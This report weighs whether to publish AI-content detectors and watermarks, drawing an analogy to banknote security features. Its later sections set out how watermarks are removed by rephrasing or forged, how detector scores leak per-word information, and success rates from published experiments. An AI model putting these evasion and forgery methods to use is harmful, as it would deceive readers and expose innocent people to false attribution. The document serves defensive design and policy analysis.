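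Attackers began using fully disclosed flaws sooner, and the attacks reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same for both kinds of disclosure. Ransbotham and Mitra write on the LSE's business blog that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, presumably because firms protected themselves faster and attackers moved on to other flaws.

Publication therefore sped up attacks without making them more frequent overall. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws and security staff had less time for each one, so publishing during a quiet period might do less harm than publishing during a busy one.

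The result depends on defenders being able to respond. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers within days, but a central bank cannot change the notes already in people's wallets. Someone who publishes a passive detector is in between, because they can retrain it, but people who downloaded the old version may keep using it.

The comparison is also limited to announcing a flaw immediately or later. It does not show what would have happened if the flaw had stayed secret permanently, which is an option for a detector's owner.

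### Which attackers can use the information

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers when publishing AI research reduces misuse. How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on what they would know without it and whether they could apply what they read. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the information but unable to discover it themselves. Among counterfeiters, these would be the petty criminals.

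The zone depends on what the team releases. A new idea helps skilled attackers most, finished code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A team can therefore shut out many unskilled attackers by publishing a paper without code, but this also shuts out unskilled defenders, and someone else may write the code later.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether defenders would have worked out the published information anyway, whether a good defence exists, and how expensive it would be to put in place everywhere. These questions favour publishing software flaws, because a patch usually fixes the flaw completely. As a counterexample, they cite a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. Publication gave burglars the method, but most building owners could fully protect themselves only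 by paying to replace their master-key system.

They tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice.

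This argument mainly concerns research that helps attackers directly, such as a better text generator. A detector is meant to help defenders, but attackers can also use it to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability and give the example of Grover, a model built in 2019 to write and detect fake news. When its developers filtered Grover's articles through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. The detector improved again after training on many of those articles. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

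It is a good reason, but the example also shows that the defender can recover with enough samples of what got through. Attackers are unlikely to provide those samples.

Grover's developers drew a different conclusion and eventually released the model. They argued that malicious people could easily build a similar model, and that other researchers needed Grover to prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that large companies such as Facebook can do that research themselves. But teachers and local newspapers cannot build their own detectors, and they may have no agreement with a company that has one.

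Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They recommend choosing as if the whole field would make the same decision. This is sensible advice for a professional body, but a single team has less reason to follow it if a similar detector will be public next month, since keeping its own secret would protect little.

### Honest people who need to know the rule

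Secrecy can also cause mistakes about people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers study this in work on strategic classification, which deals with people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule. In the usual example, people applying for a bank loan might open extra credit cards to improve their scores, even though this does not make them more likely to repay.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true score is at least 600, and anyone can easily inflate their score by up to 50 points. The bank therefore sets the cutoff at 650. If it publishes the cutoff, only people with a true score of at least 600 can reach it, and they all know to do so, so the bank makes no mistakes.

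Now suppose the bank keeps the bar secret and applicants guess that it is 640. People with true scores between 600 and 639 raise them to 640 and stop. People between 640 and 649 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank rejects both groups, so a guess that is 10 points too low makes it lose every good borrower between 600 and 649. If applicants had guessed 660 instead, only those between 600 and 609 would have lost out, because they would have thought they couldn't reach the bar.

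In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. They prove that this price is positive if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people larger than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can only correct mistakes that the published rule would have made, so if it changes more than twice that many outcomes, it must create more mistakes than it corrects.

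One test of secrecy used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform, and simulated applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Secrecy increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, the secret rule refused about half of the qualified applicants whom the open rule would have approved. People with few connections on the platform had less information and so were at greater risk.

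The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces errors. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where people's wrong guesses about the rule canceled out the rule's own mistakes. Their simulated bank also used a rule designed for applicants who know the cutoff. A bank that could predict how applicants would guess could adjust its rule and avoid much of the damage from secrecy.

The larger limitation is that a bank and a qualified borrower both want the loan to go through, whereas someone disguising an AI-written essay wants the detector to be wrong. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) addresses this difference. In its model, the decision-maker sometimes chooses its rule at random, and it does better to hide that choice from a pure adversary but reveal it to people who are merely trying to get a good result. For example, it can occasionally announce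 a rule that approves everyone, so that nobody has a reason to disguise their features and it can learn what people are really like.

These results therefore support openness towards honest people more than towards attackers. A student who writes her own essays may want to know whether using a grammar checker could get her flagged, and a clear explanation of the university's rule would prevent some false positives. The same explanation might help a cheating classmate avoid detection. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the people adapting to the rule are honest, and on whether the university can explain it without releasing a detector that cheaters can practise on.

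### A break-even calculation

A simple formula can show how much adaptation a published check can withstand. The formula and its numbers are this report's own illustration, not the results of a study.

Let r be the share of items that someone checks, with r_s for a secret detector and r_p for a published one. Let d be the chance that a check catches an attacker who has not adapted, and e the chance that it catches one who has. Let a be the share of attackers who adapt because of publication. The secret detector catches r_s × d of the attackers. Publishing it catches more if

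r_p × [(1 − a)d + ae] > r_s × d

Solving for a gives the break-even share:

a* = (1 − r_s/r_p) × d/(d − e)

Publication is worthwhile if fewer than a* of the attackers adapt. Suppose that the detector catches 90% of unadapted attackers and 20% of adapted ones:

| Share of items checked | Caught if secret | Caught if published and nobody adapts | Caught if published and everyone adapts | Break-even a* |
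|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 50% | 4.5% | 45% | 10% | above 1 |
| Rises from 40% to 50% | 36% | 45% | 10% | about 0.26 |
| Stays at 100% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0 |

In the first case, hardly anyone used the detector while it was secret, so publishing it does more good than harm even if every attacker adapts. The same is true whenever publishing increases checking by a factor greater than d/e, which is 4.5 here. In the second case, publishing adds only a few checks and does net harm once about a quarter of the attackers adapt. In the third, the owner already checks everything, so publishing adds no checks and does net harm if any attacker adapts. This third case applies to a central bank's own sorting machines, which examine every note that passes through them.

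The break-even share also depends heavily on how often the detector still catches attackers who have adapted to it. If it caught 60% of them, a* in the second case would rise from 0.26 to 0.6. A team deciding whether to publish would therefore learn a lot by testing its detector against people who have practised on it.

The formula assumes that nobody adapts while the detector is secret. If half of the attackers had already found a way around it, the secret detector would catch only 22% of attackers in the second case. If publication then led just under a third of the remaining attackers to adapt, it would break even.

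Publicity may also deter people from trying. Suppose there are 100 attackers in the third case and publication leads 10% of them to adapt. The number who get through rises from 10 to 17. To bring it back to 10, publicity would have to deter about 41 of the 100 attackers.

More checking also means more false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the innocent items it checks, and there are 100,000 innocent items, raising the share checked from 5% to 50% increases false accusations from 50 to 500. The first case is therefore less attractive if each accusation could get a student expelled. The formula also leaves out forgery, which a published detector could make easier.

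Finally, the formula describes a detector that never changes. Suppose half of the attackers adapt in the second case, so the published detector catches 27.5%, less than the secret one. If the owner repairs the published detector after six months, and attackers need at least another six months to adapt again, it will catch 45% for the rest of the year. Its average for the year is then just over 36%, slightly more than the secret detector's.

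## Which AI detectors resemble which banknote features?

A security feature proves that a banknote is genuine, while an AI watermark shows that content is artificial. A counterfeiter therefore has to reproduce a feature that is difficult to make, but someone evading a watermark only has to destroy it. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) note in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that an AI watermark should be hard to remove, rather than hard to forge like a traditional watermark.

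The two checks also differ when the mark is missing. A cashier who can't find the hologram rejects the note, but a teacher who finds no watermark in an essay has learned little, because essays that students write themselves have no watermark either.

Central banks can describe a hologram publicly because a description doesn't provide the equipment to make one. Murdoch and Laurie observed that intaglio printing and paper watermarks were well known and still quite secure. But the key to an AI watermark is only information, and someone who has it can forge the mark by choosing the words that carry it, or remove the mark by avoiding those words.

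Most current watermarking schemes use the same key to embed the watermark and to detect it, so anyone who holds the detector can also forge the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues point to schemes whose public key lets people detect the watermark but not forge it. Susser and colleagues doubt that these schemes are practical yet, and cite theoretical work suggesting that such watermarks would be easy to damage.

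Releasing a watermark's key is therefore much riskier than describing a hologram, but publishing the watermarking method is not. A person can weaken the mark by rewording the text with a second AI model, without knowing the key or the method. For this reason, Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies could disclose their watermark settings without making removal easier.

The closest matches between AI checks and banknote checks are:

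| AI check | Closest banknote check | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record on genuine media | Public feature | Get a trusted signer's key, or trick the signer |
| Watermark detector | Detector in copiers and software | Damage a planted signal |
| Passive detector | Detector in copiers and software | Change the patterns that give AI content away |
| Unpublished provider check | Covert feature | Avoid a check without seeing its results |

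### Signed records and public features

An industry coalition called C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) publishes a standard for attaching signed records to images, video, audio and documents. It calls these records content credentials. If a news photographer uses a camera that supports the standard, the process works like this:

1. The camera creates a record of when and how it took the picture.
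2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key.
4. A reader's software checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hash again, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers.

If someone alters the picture, the hashes no longer match, and if someone alters the record, the signature fails. C2PA can publish the public key and the checking software because neither reveals the private key. As with a hologram, a forger can know exactly how the check works and still be unable to make something that passes it. The comparison is imperfect because people need software to check a record, whereas they can check a hologram by tilting the note.

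A photographer who attaches content credentials, a record of an image's origin, to a photo wants that record to survive. AI companies attach the same kind of record to images their models make, but a person who wants to pass off such an image as a photograph can remove the record by taking a screenshot. Content credentials therefore resemble a banknote's public features only on content whose owner wants people to recognise it.

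### What a missing or valid record proves

A missing provenance record proves very little. Most files never had one, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove records. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without a record.

Susser and colleagues note that removing a record would stop being useful if people treated its absence as suspicious. But that would be fair only if almost all genuine content had a record. A central bank can put a hologram on every note it prints, but nobody can attach a record to every photograph. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a citizen who films human rights abuses without access to signing tools. Distrusting everything unsigned would help the abusers dismiss the footage.

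A valid record shows who signed a file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but not that the contents are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a record can label an image as human-made and pass every cryptographic check even if an AI model made the image.

Photographer Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later, one checking tool still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid. Neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

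They also found that attackers could replace a record's timestamp without detection, and that some genuine records stopped validating within a year. They advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence yet. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, is more optimistic. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake.

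These flaws are not a good reason to keep the standard secret. Outside researchers could analyse it because it was public, and C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3. But version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns, and attackers can read about the unfixed flaws too.

### Watermark and passive detectors and the copier detector

AI watermark detectors resemble Photoshop's banknote detector more than any feature shoppers check on a note. A counterfeiter using Photoshop needs a scanned banknote to pass as an ordinary picture, just as an evader needs AI text to pass as human-written. Both are trying to remove a signal, and if they have a copy of the detector, both can keep testing altered versions until one passes.

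The match is looser for passive detectors, because nobody planted the patterns they rely on. But evaders can use repeated testing against them in the same way. Young and colleagues also warn that passive detectors are easy to trick once people know how they work.

The match also depends on where the detector runs. OpenAI has a public checker where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to look for content credentials and Google's SynthID watermark. Because people must send their files to OpenAI, the company can limit how many they test, which central banks could not do with Photoshop's banknote detector. Young and colleagues still recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens a watermark detector to the public.

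Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can ask an AI tool to make a trivial edit, and the tool will add its mark to the result. A detector that reports only "AI" will then mislead people, even though the mark is authentic and nobody has stolen a key. This attack has no banknote equivalent, because a central bank will not print a hologram on a customer's own paper. Young and colleagues suggest showing people which part of the image changed, and in this case that detail protects honest users better than a bare verdict.

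### Unpublished provider checks and covert features

AI companies can keep some checks secret, such as an unannounced second watermark or the rules that flag an account for review. These resemble covert banknote features because they run only on the owner's equipment and outsiders cannot practise evading them.

A secret detector resembles the secret features checked by a central bank's sorting machines only if the company also keeps the detector's results secret. A counterfeiter has usually spent a note long before it reaches those machines, so he doesn't find out whether it passed. A user whose request is refused within a second knows immediately that it failed. A company could get closer to the banknote case by reviewing accounts weekly, but harmful activity would then continue for longer.

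Central banks can also inspect notes when they come back through commercial banks, but AI text may never return to the company whose model generated it. A secret watermark check therefore catches only text that somebody submits, and few people will submit text to a check they don't know about.

An AI company could also copy the reserve feature by embedding two watermarks and offering a public test for only one. If people learned to remove the first, the company could start testing for the second, which older content would already carry. This would work best against removal that targets a specific watermark, since a complete rewrite would destroy both. Young and colleagues also note that repeatedly marking the same file eventually causes detection errors.

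### Hiding details without relying on them

In a 2004 talk, Murdoch and Laurie described document security as a mature field from which computer security could learn. They found that computer security specialists generally disapproved of secrecy about how a system works, while document specialists had mixed opinions. They thought that relying on secrecy is unwise but that hiding some information can help. Central banks follow roughly this approach when they advertise a watermark but keep the details of machine-readable features secret.

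This advice would favour publishing an AI watermark's method while limiting access to its detector. It is harder to apply to a passive detector, which has no key to keep secret.

Murdoch and Laurie also warned that features can interfere with one another. For example, intaglio printing over a paper watermark makes the watermark harder to see. AI marks have a similar problem, because a file's signed record may list a human author while its watermark points to an AI model. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a disagreement as a useful reason to investigate. That is reasonable for a newspaper with a forensic team, but the disagreement may confuse an ordinary reader.

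### Failed attempts and copied successes

A counterfeiter who fails loses the note and may go to prison, while someone who fails to get an essay past an AI detector can usually edit it and try again. Removing a mark from AI content might not be illegal, although Young and colleagues report that China's rules forbid deleting, altering or concealing labels on it.

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, someone with 20 risk-free attempts at evading an AI detector has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A counterfeiter who has the same chance per attempt, but is arrested after one in five failures, has only a 36% chance of succeeding before he is caught, even if he is willing to keep trying indefinitely. Risk-free retries weaken the case for unlimited access to a detector, but they are not a reason to hide its error rates. A company could restore some of the risk by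 requiring users to identify themselves and logging their tests.

Successful evasion is also easier to copy with AI detectors than with banknotes. A counterfeiter who learns to imitate a hologram still has to make one for every note, but someone who writes a working removal tool can give it to a million people at almost no cost.

Murdoch and Laurie observed that complexity can deter counterfeiters when their equipment is worse than the issuer's. In computer security, they argued, complexity is more likely to hide flaws from the designers. People evading AI detectors also often have good equipment, since they can download capable models to reword text. These differences from counterfeiting make publishing a detector more dangerous, but they also make secrecy more fragile, because one skilled person can reveal the secret to everyone else.

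### How quickly the defender can recover

Replacing banknotes takes years. An AI company can change a watermark key for new content almost immediately, though it has to keep the old key to recognise content it has already marked.

Developers can retrain passive detectors too. In Microsoft's experiments, attacks by people without access to a detector's inner workings succeeded 41% of the time. After the developers trained the detector on the attack images, the rate fell to 2%. Young and colleagues expect this kind of training to help against less sophisticated attacks. The result doesn't show how well the retrained detector would handle a new attack method.

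Being able to repair a detector quickly strengthens the case for publishing it, because a mistake does less lasting damage. A university could also run an improved detector on last year's essays, so a student who passed once could still be caught later. But attackers can update their methods quickly too, and fast repair helps only if the developer finds out what they are doing.

### One issuer and many model makers

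A central bank controls the design of every genuine note in its currency. But AI content comes from many companies with different watermarks and keys, and from open-weight models, which people can download and run without adding any mark, so a person can often avoid a particular watermark by using another model.

This weakens the case for secrecy, because hiding one company's detector doesn't close the other routes. It also makes publication less useful, since a negative result doesn't rule out AI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's checker gives no firm conclusion when it finds no mark.

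Testing for every company's watermark would also multiply false positives. Suppose a university runs 20 detectors on 10,000 human-written essays, and each detector wrongly flags one essay in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the university will wrongly flag about 198 essays, compared with ten using a single detector.

Companies could reduce this problem by sharing a watermark and a detector. OpenAI has moved towards this by using SynthID for images and audio, although its tool recognised only OpenAI's content at launch. A shared detector would be much more useful to a newspaper or a school, but a method that evaded it would work on many companies' output.

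### Who bears the loss

Anyone left holding a counterfeit note loses its value, so people have a reason to check notes before accepting them. Someone who shares a fake photograph of a neighbour may lose nothing, even if the neighbour loses a job because of it. Releasing a detector to readers may therefore increase checking less than advertising a banknote feature does, which weakens the case for publishing it to everyone. There is a stronger case for giving it to editors, who have reputations to protect, and to people who appear in fake images.

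It is also stronger for people who face false accusations. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still cannot test text for Claude's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues add that someone whose writing is wrongly attributed to a model would have to rely on the company's own tools to challenge the result. A falsely accused student could lose her degree, which is a much greater loss than the €20 an honest shopper loses on a counterfeit note.

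## How much does a public watermark detector help someone remove or forge the mark?

A watermark detector that answers only yes or no helps people remove the mark a little and hardly helps them forge it. A detector that also shows its scores makes both much easier. Milis and colleagues found this in October 2026, in the first experiments to measure how much each level of access helps an attacker. Researchers had long assumed that the help was large.

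Four of the paper's five authors list Meta's AI laboratory as an affiliation, including Milis, who did the work there as an intern. Meta has promised to mark its own AI-generated text, so it has an interest in whether companies can open their detectors safely. But the paper reports attacks that often beat its proposal, which is some reassurance.

### How each word gets a score

Suppose a model using the Gumbel-max scheme has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" a probability of 0.4. The key and the preceding words produce a number r for each, say 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey". The software compares 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.31, with 0.8^(1/0.4), about 0.57. It picks "grey" because the second number is larger, even though "overcast" was more likely.

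The detector does not need the model's probabilities. It uses the key to work out that r was 0.8 for "grey" and adds −ln(1 − 0.8), or about 1.61, to the passage's total:

S = Σ −ln(1 − r)

If a person had written "overcast" there, the detector would have added only 0.69.

A token in unmarked text adds 1 to the detector's score on average. In marked text, tokens the model was less likely to pick add more. A token with a probability of one half adds 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of one tenth adds about 2.9. A token the model was certain to pick adds 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

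The detector uses the total and the number of tokens to calculate a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. It reports a watermark if the p-value is low enough.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of AI watermarking, points out that Gumbel-max leaves the model's word frequencies unchanged only if the preceding tokens used in the calculation do not repeat. If a phrase appears twice, the key produces the same numbers and favours the same next word. Google's and Meta's schemes avoid this by not marking the word that follows a repeated phrase.

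The mark is also fragile because it depends on preceding tokens. In the experiments, r depended on a token and the three before it, so changing one token changes up to four scores. If someone changes a random 10% of tokens, each position has about a 66% chance of keeping its signal. The chance falls to 32% if they change a quarter of the tokens and to 6% if they change half.

### Testing three levels of access

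Milis and colleagues generated watermarked answers to 1,000 questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the answers averaged about 360 tokens. The researchers tested removal by trying to make these answers pass as unmarked, and forgery by trying to make 1,000 human-written answers appear marked. They set the detector's false positive rate at 0.001.

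They altered the texts either by having a second AI model rephrase everything or by having software replace up to 10% of the words. Some simulated attackers had no detector, some had verdict-only access, and some had full access, with a score for every token. These are the success rates against a Gumbel-max watermark with one key:

| Attack | No access | Verdict-only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
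| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

### Removal was already easy

Rephrasing removed the mark from seven in ten texts without a detector. A determined person may succeed more often, because the rephrasing model in this test came from the same family as the model that wrote the answers. In a test on a two-key watermark, rephrasing without detector access succeeded 82.0% of the time with the related model, but 98.5% and 99.1% with two unrelated ones. The unrelated models also changed the text more.

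People already use this approach. Milis and colleagues looked at a watermark remover on GitHub and found that it cleans up unusual characters, which has no effect on this kind of mark, and then uses a commercial AI model to rephrase the text.

Secrecy does protect against someone who wants to change very few words. Replacing up to a tenth of the words removed the mark 72.2% of the time with full access to the detector, but only 1.5% of the time without access. Seeing the scores therefore greatly helps someone passing off a carefully worded legal argument, but adds little for a student who doesn't mind a rewritten essay.

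Letting attackers see only the detector's verdicts raised the success rate of removing the mark by rephrasing from 70.4% to 81.4%. They could test several versions and keep the first that passed, which also left the text slightly closer to the original. Out of every 1,000 people who rephrase a marked text, the detector catches 186 when they can see its verdicts, compared with 296 when they have no access, a fall of more than a third.

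More checking could make up for that. By the break-even formula for publishing a detector, making it public would still catch more of these people if the number of texts checked rose by about 60%, even if every attacker used it. With full access, the detector catches only one in 1,000, so checking would have to increase almost 300-fold. A newspaper or university that has no detector now could easily bring about a 60% increase, but a 300-fold increase is hard to imagine.

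An attacker could do better than the verdict-only figures, because the simulated attackers used the verdict only to decide when to stop. Murdoch learned much more from Photoshop's yes-or-no answers by finding images on the borderline, and a patient person might do something similar with text. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting queries or giving random answers close to the threshold, but tested neither defence.

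### Forgery is the larger new risk

Forgery almost never worked without access to the detector, so a detector that reveals too much creates a danger that hardly existed before. With full access, changing up to a tenth of the words made more than half of the human answers appear marked. A different watermark, Maryland, sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and nudges the model towards the green ones. It was even easier to forge, and rephrasing succeeded 78.6% of the time.

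A forged watermark might harm a student by making their essay appear to come from a chatbot, or an AI company by making a libel appear to come from its model.

The 0.6% success rate with verdict-only access is close to what chance would produce. Every unmarked text has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, so a forger who submits five or six versions should succeed about that often. But a forger may need only one success against one person, so a query limit matters even when the detector returns only a verdict. If each attempt were independent, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one false positive, while a limit of 20 queries a day would keep the chance to about 2% a day.

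People can also forge a watermark without a detector. One method infers the pattern from a large collection of marked text. In experiments, most of its forgeries succeeded when r depended on the two preceding tokens, but at most 3% did when r depended on three. A company can therefore mostly prevent this kind of forgery by making r depend on three tokens.

Someone can make a chatbot appear to have written something it didn't by slightly editing text that carries its watermark. Suppose a chatbot writes a polite profile of a local councillor, and someone inserts a sentence accusing her of taking bribes. Nearly all the words still carry the mark, so the detector correctly finds it, and readers may wrongly conclude that the chatbot made the accusation. Keeping the detector secret does not prevent this. Making the watermark better at surviving edits helps against removal but makes this kind of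 forgery easier.

### Why a confidence score reveals so much

If a detector shows a p-value, anyone who knows the scheme can calculate S from it, because the p-value depends only on S and the length of the text. Showing a p-value still seems fairer than a bare yes or no, since a teacher might reasonably want to know how strong the evidence is.

They can then compare two nearly identical texts. If one scores 231 and the other 227, the words that differ account for roughly four points. With enough comparisons, they can estimate how much each word contributes to the score, which full access would show them directly.

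Score access is still less convenient for an attacker than full access. It takes at least twice as many queries, and the estimates are noisy when an edit also changes the scores of the words after it. Query limits should therefore help. Milis and colleagues reason from the formula here and don't report separate success rates for score access.

A company could give honest users some of the same information by publishing the detector's error rates for texts of different lengths. A teacher would learn that a verdict on 100 words is much less reliable than one on 1,000, without the company revealing anything about particular words to forgers.

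### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company publishes one key and keeps another private. They build on TextSeal, a Meta watermark that already uses one of two keys, picked at random, for each token. Anyone could use the public key to calculate a score, S_pub. The company would also calculate S_priv with its private key and average the two scores to decide whether a text carries the mark.

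This makes the public detector weaker, because it can use only about half of the signal. It missed 9.0% of unaltered marked answers, compared with 1.7% for the detector with both keys. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public detector found the mark 24.6% of the time and the detector with both keys found it 57.7% of the time, so someone checking a single paragraph with the public detector would usually get no useful result.

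In return, the company can look for signs that someone has exploited the public key. It calculates:

T = S_pub − S_priv

Removing the public half of the mark lowers S_pub more than S_priv, which makes T negative. Forging the public half raises S_pub and leaves S_priv about the same, which makes T positive.

The company judges whether T is suspiciously far from zero by looking at the difference between each token's two scores. If nobody has tampered with the text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and each scores one point lower under the public key, so T is −10. Only one of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of plus and minus signs gives a total that low, so the p-value is 1/1,024. This is just below the 0.001 threshold, so the company concludes that someone tried to remove the mark.

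One small exception can change the result. If nine tokens score two points lower and the tenth scores 0.1 points higher, T is −17.9. Two of the 1,024 combinations give a total that low or lower, so the p-value is 2/1,024 and the test does not flag the text. A real text has too many combinations to list, so the software tries 50,000 random ones.

Ordinary rewriting weakens both halves of the mark about equally and leaves T near zero. This protects a student who rewrites a paragraph for style from an accusation of tampering, but it also means that the test misses people who remove the mark by rephrasing without access. The researchers tried to catch them by making the public half more fragile, but this weakened the main detector more than it improved the tampering test.

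The second test also adds false positives, because an unmarked text can now be flagged either for appearing marked or for appearing to have had a mark removed. A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays with both tests should expect about 20 false flags instead of 10. Wrongly accusing a student of removing a watermark may be worse than wrongly accusing her of using AI, because it implies that she also tried to cover it up.

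### How well the split works

The attackers in these results had full access to the public half of the TextSeal watermark. In the last two columns, an attack counts as successful only if it got past both of the company's private tests.

| Attack | Fooled the public detector | Succeeded with full access | Succeeded with no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 100% | 63.4% | 81.7% |
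| Removal by changing 10% of words | 99.8% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
| Removal by changing 20% of words | 99.9% | 2.9% | 26.9% |
| Forgery by changing 20% of words | 99.3% | 18.8% | close to 0% |

Attackers who used the public key to change 20% of the words nearly always left an imbalance that the company could detect, and they would have done better editing without it. The key did help attackers who made lighter changes. It also helped forgers, who succeeded almost a fifth of the time and would otherwise have had practically no chance.

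These attackers did not know about the tampering test. Milis and colleagues then simulated more careful attackers, who tried to alter the public score enough to change the company's verdict without creating a suspicious gap. The most successful word-editing forger passed the first private test 69.8% of the time, but the tampering test caught just over a third of those forgeries, lowering the success rate to 44.7%. When the forger pushed the public score further, the success rate fell to 28.8% because the gap became easier to spot.

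Careful attackers removed the mark by rephrasing in up to 98.7% of cases, compared with about 81% for attackers with no access. Attackers cannot see the private score, so they have to guess how much to rephrase, although published experiments like this one make the guess easier.

The 44.7% figure applies only if the forger can at least see the public detector's confidence score. A company whose service returns only a verdict does not reveal that score, and it could use both keys to produce the verdict, so it would have little reason to split the watermark. The split matters more if the company wants to hand out a working key, so that a social network or an email program can check text itself without sending every message to the company.

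The two keys resemble a banknote's public and covert features, because the company can use its private key to recheck what the public detector has accepted. But unlike a description of a hologram, the public key can also be used to forge the mark. A teacher using the public detector would mistake nearly all of these forgeries for real watermarks. A student accused on that basis would have to persuade the company to run its private tests, and even those might wrongly support the accusation.

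The split therefore protects a company that wants to deny producing a text better than it protects a person who cannot reach the company. A company could reduce the problem by offering a free private check to anyone accused on the basis of the public detector.

Results were similar for two other small models. When forgers changed up to 10% of the words, 16% to 20% of the forgeries passed both tests on all three models. The split also worked with versions of the Maryland watermark and SynthID-Text, the method that Google published and Anthropic adapted.

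It worked less evenly across languages. In a test of 17 languages, informed word changes removed the mark from 1.4% of English texts after both tests and from 63.9% of Hindi texts, whose watermark was much weaker to begin with. Forgery succeeded for 7.0% of English texts and 35.7% of Pashto texts. Each language had 72 texts or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a company should not assume that results in English will hold in other languages.

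The researchers also measured damage to the text with software rather than human readers. One attempted forgery changed "different ways to resize a ring" to "different ways that resize a ring". An attacker would have to fix such mistakes or hope nobody noticed, so some of the attacks counted as successful might be less useful in practice.

### Watermarks that anyone can check but nobody can forge

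Cryptographers have tried to embed the kind of signature that content credentials use in the words of a text, so that it survives copying and pasting. Anyone could then check the mark with a public key that can't be used to forge it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes one such scheme.

In Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, the model writes text in blocks. It generates alternative versions of a block until a calculation on the words gives the next piece of the signature, then moves on to the next block. A reader's software recovers the pieces and checks the complete signature. Fairoze and colleagues prove that someone with the detector cannot forge the mark, and that nobody without the public key can distinguish the text from ordinary output. They also built a working version.

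Editing is a problem for this scheme because a watermark must survive ordinary changes to be useful, while a signature is secure because it fails if even a small part is wrong. The scheme can correct some errors, which helps with passages where the model has little choice of words, but it still needs a long enough stretch of the text to survive.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives a formula for the length at which detection is guaranteed in one version of the scheme:

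2 × block length × (1 + number of bits in the signature)

With blocks of 20 tokens and a 256-bit signature, the guarantee requires 10,280 tokens, or roughly 7,700 words. Detection may work on shorter passages, but the guarantee would not cover most student essays. The proof also assumes that every block is too unpredictable to guess, which would fit a recipe or a page of code poorly.

Fairoze and other colleagues later described what such a watermark would need to survive editing. Milis and colleagues summarise that work as showing that a suitable watermark can exist in principle but is not yet practical to build. They found no cryptographic scheme that combines speed, resistance to removal and public checking. Other researchers have trained separate neural networks to add and detect a mark, so that the detector can be released without the means of adding the mark, but this approach has no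 mathematical guarantee against forgery.

A cryptographic watermark is most likely to survive when nobody wants to remove it, for example when someone has an AI agent send an email and wants the recipient to know where it came from. But most emails are short, which makes a watermark harder to detect, and the sender could attach a digital signature instead. A watermark is worth using mainly when the text passes through programs that discard attachments and metadata.

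### What the companies release

None of these designs has yet given the public a reliable way to check text from the largest AI companies. The technology news site GeekWire reports that only 82 of the roughly 190 signatories to the European code signed the part that covers marking, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the Gumbel-max watermark in 2022 and formerly worked at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

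Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide but offers the text detector only as a private preview, with plans to widen access over time. Its free public Content Checker is built to find content credentials in files, not watermarks in text. The company warns that six older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings, so a mark can be missing because of an ordinary technical choice.

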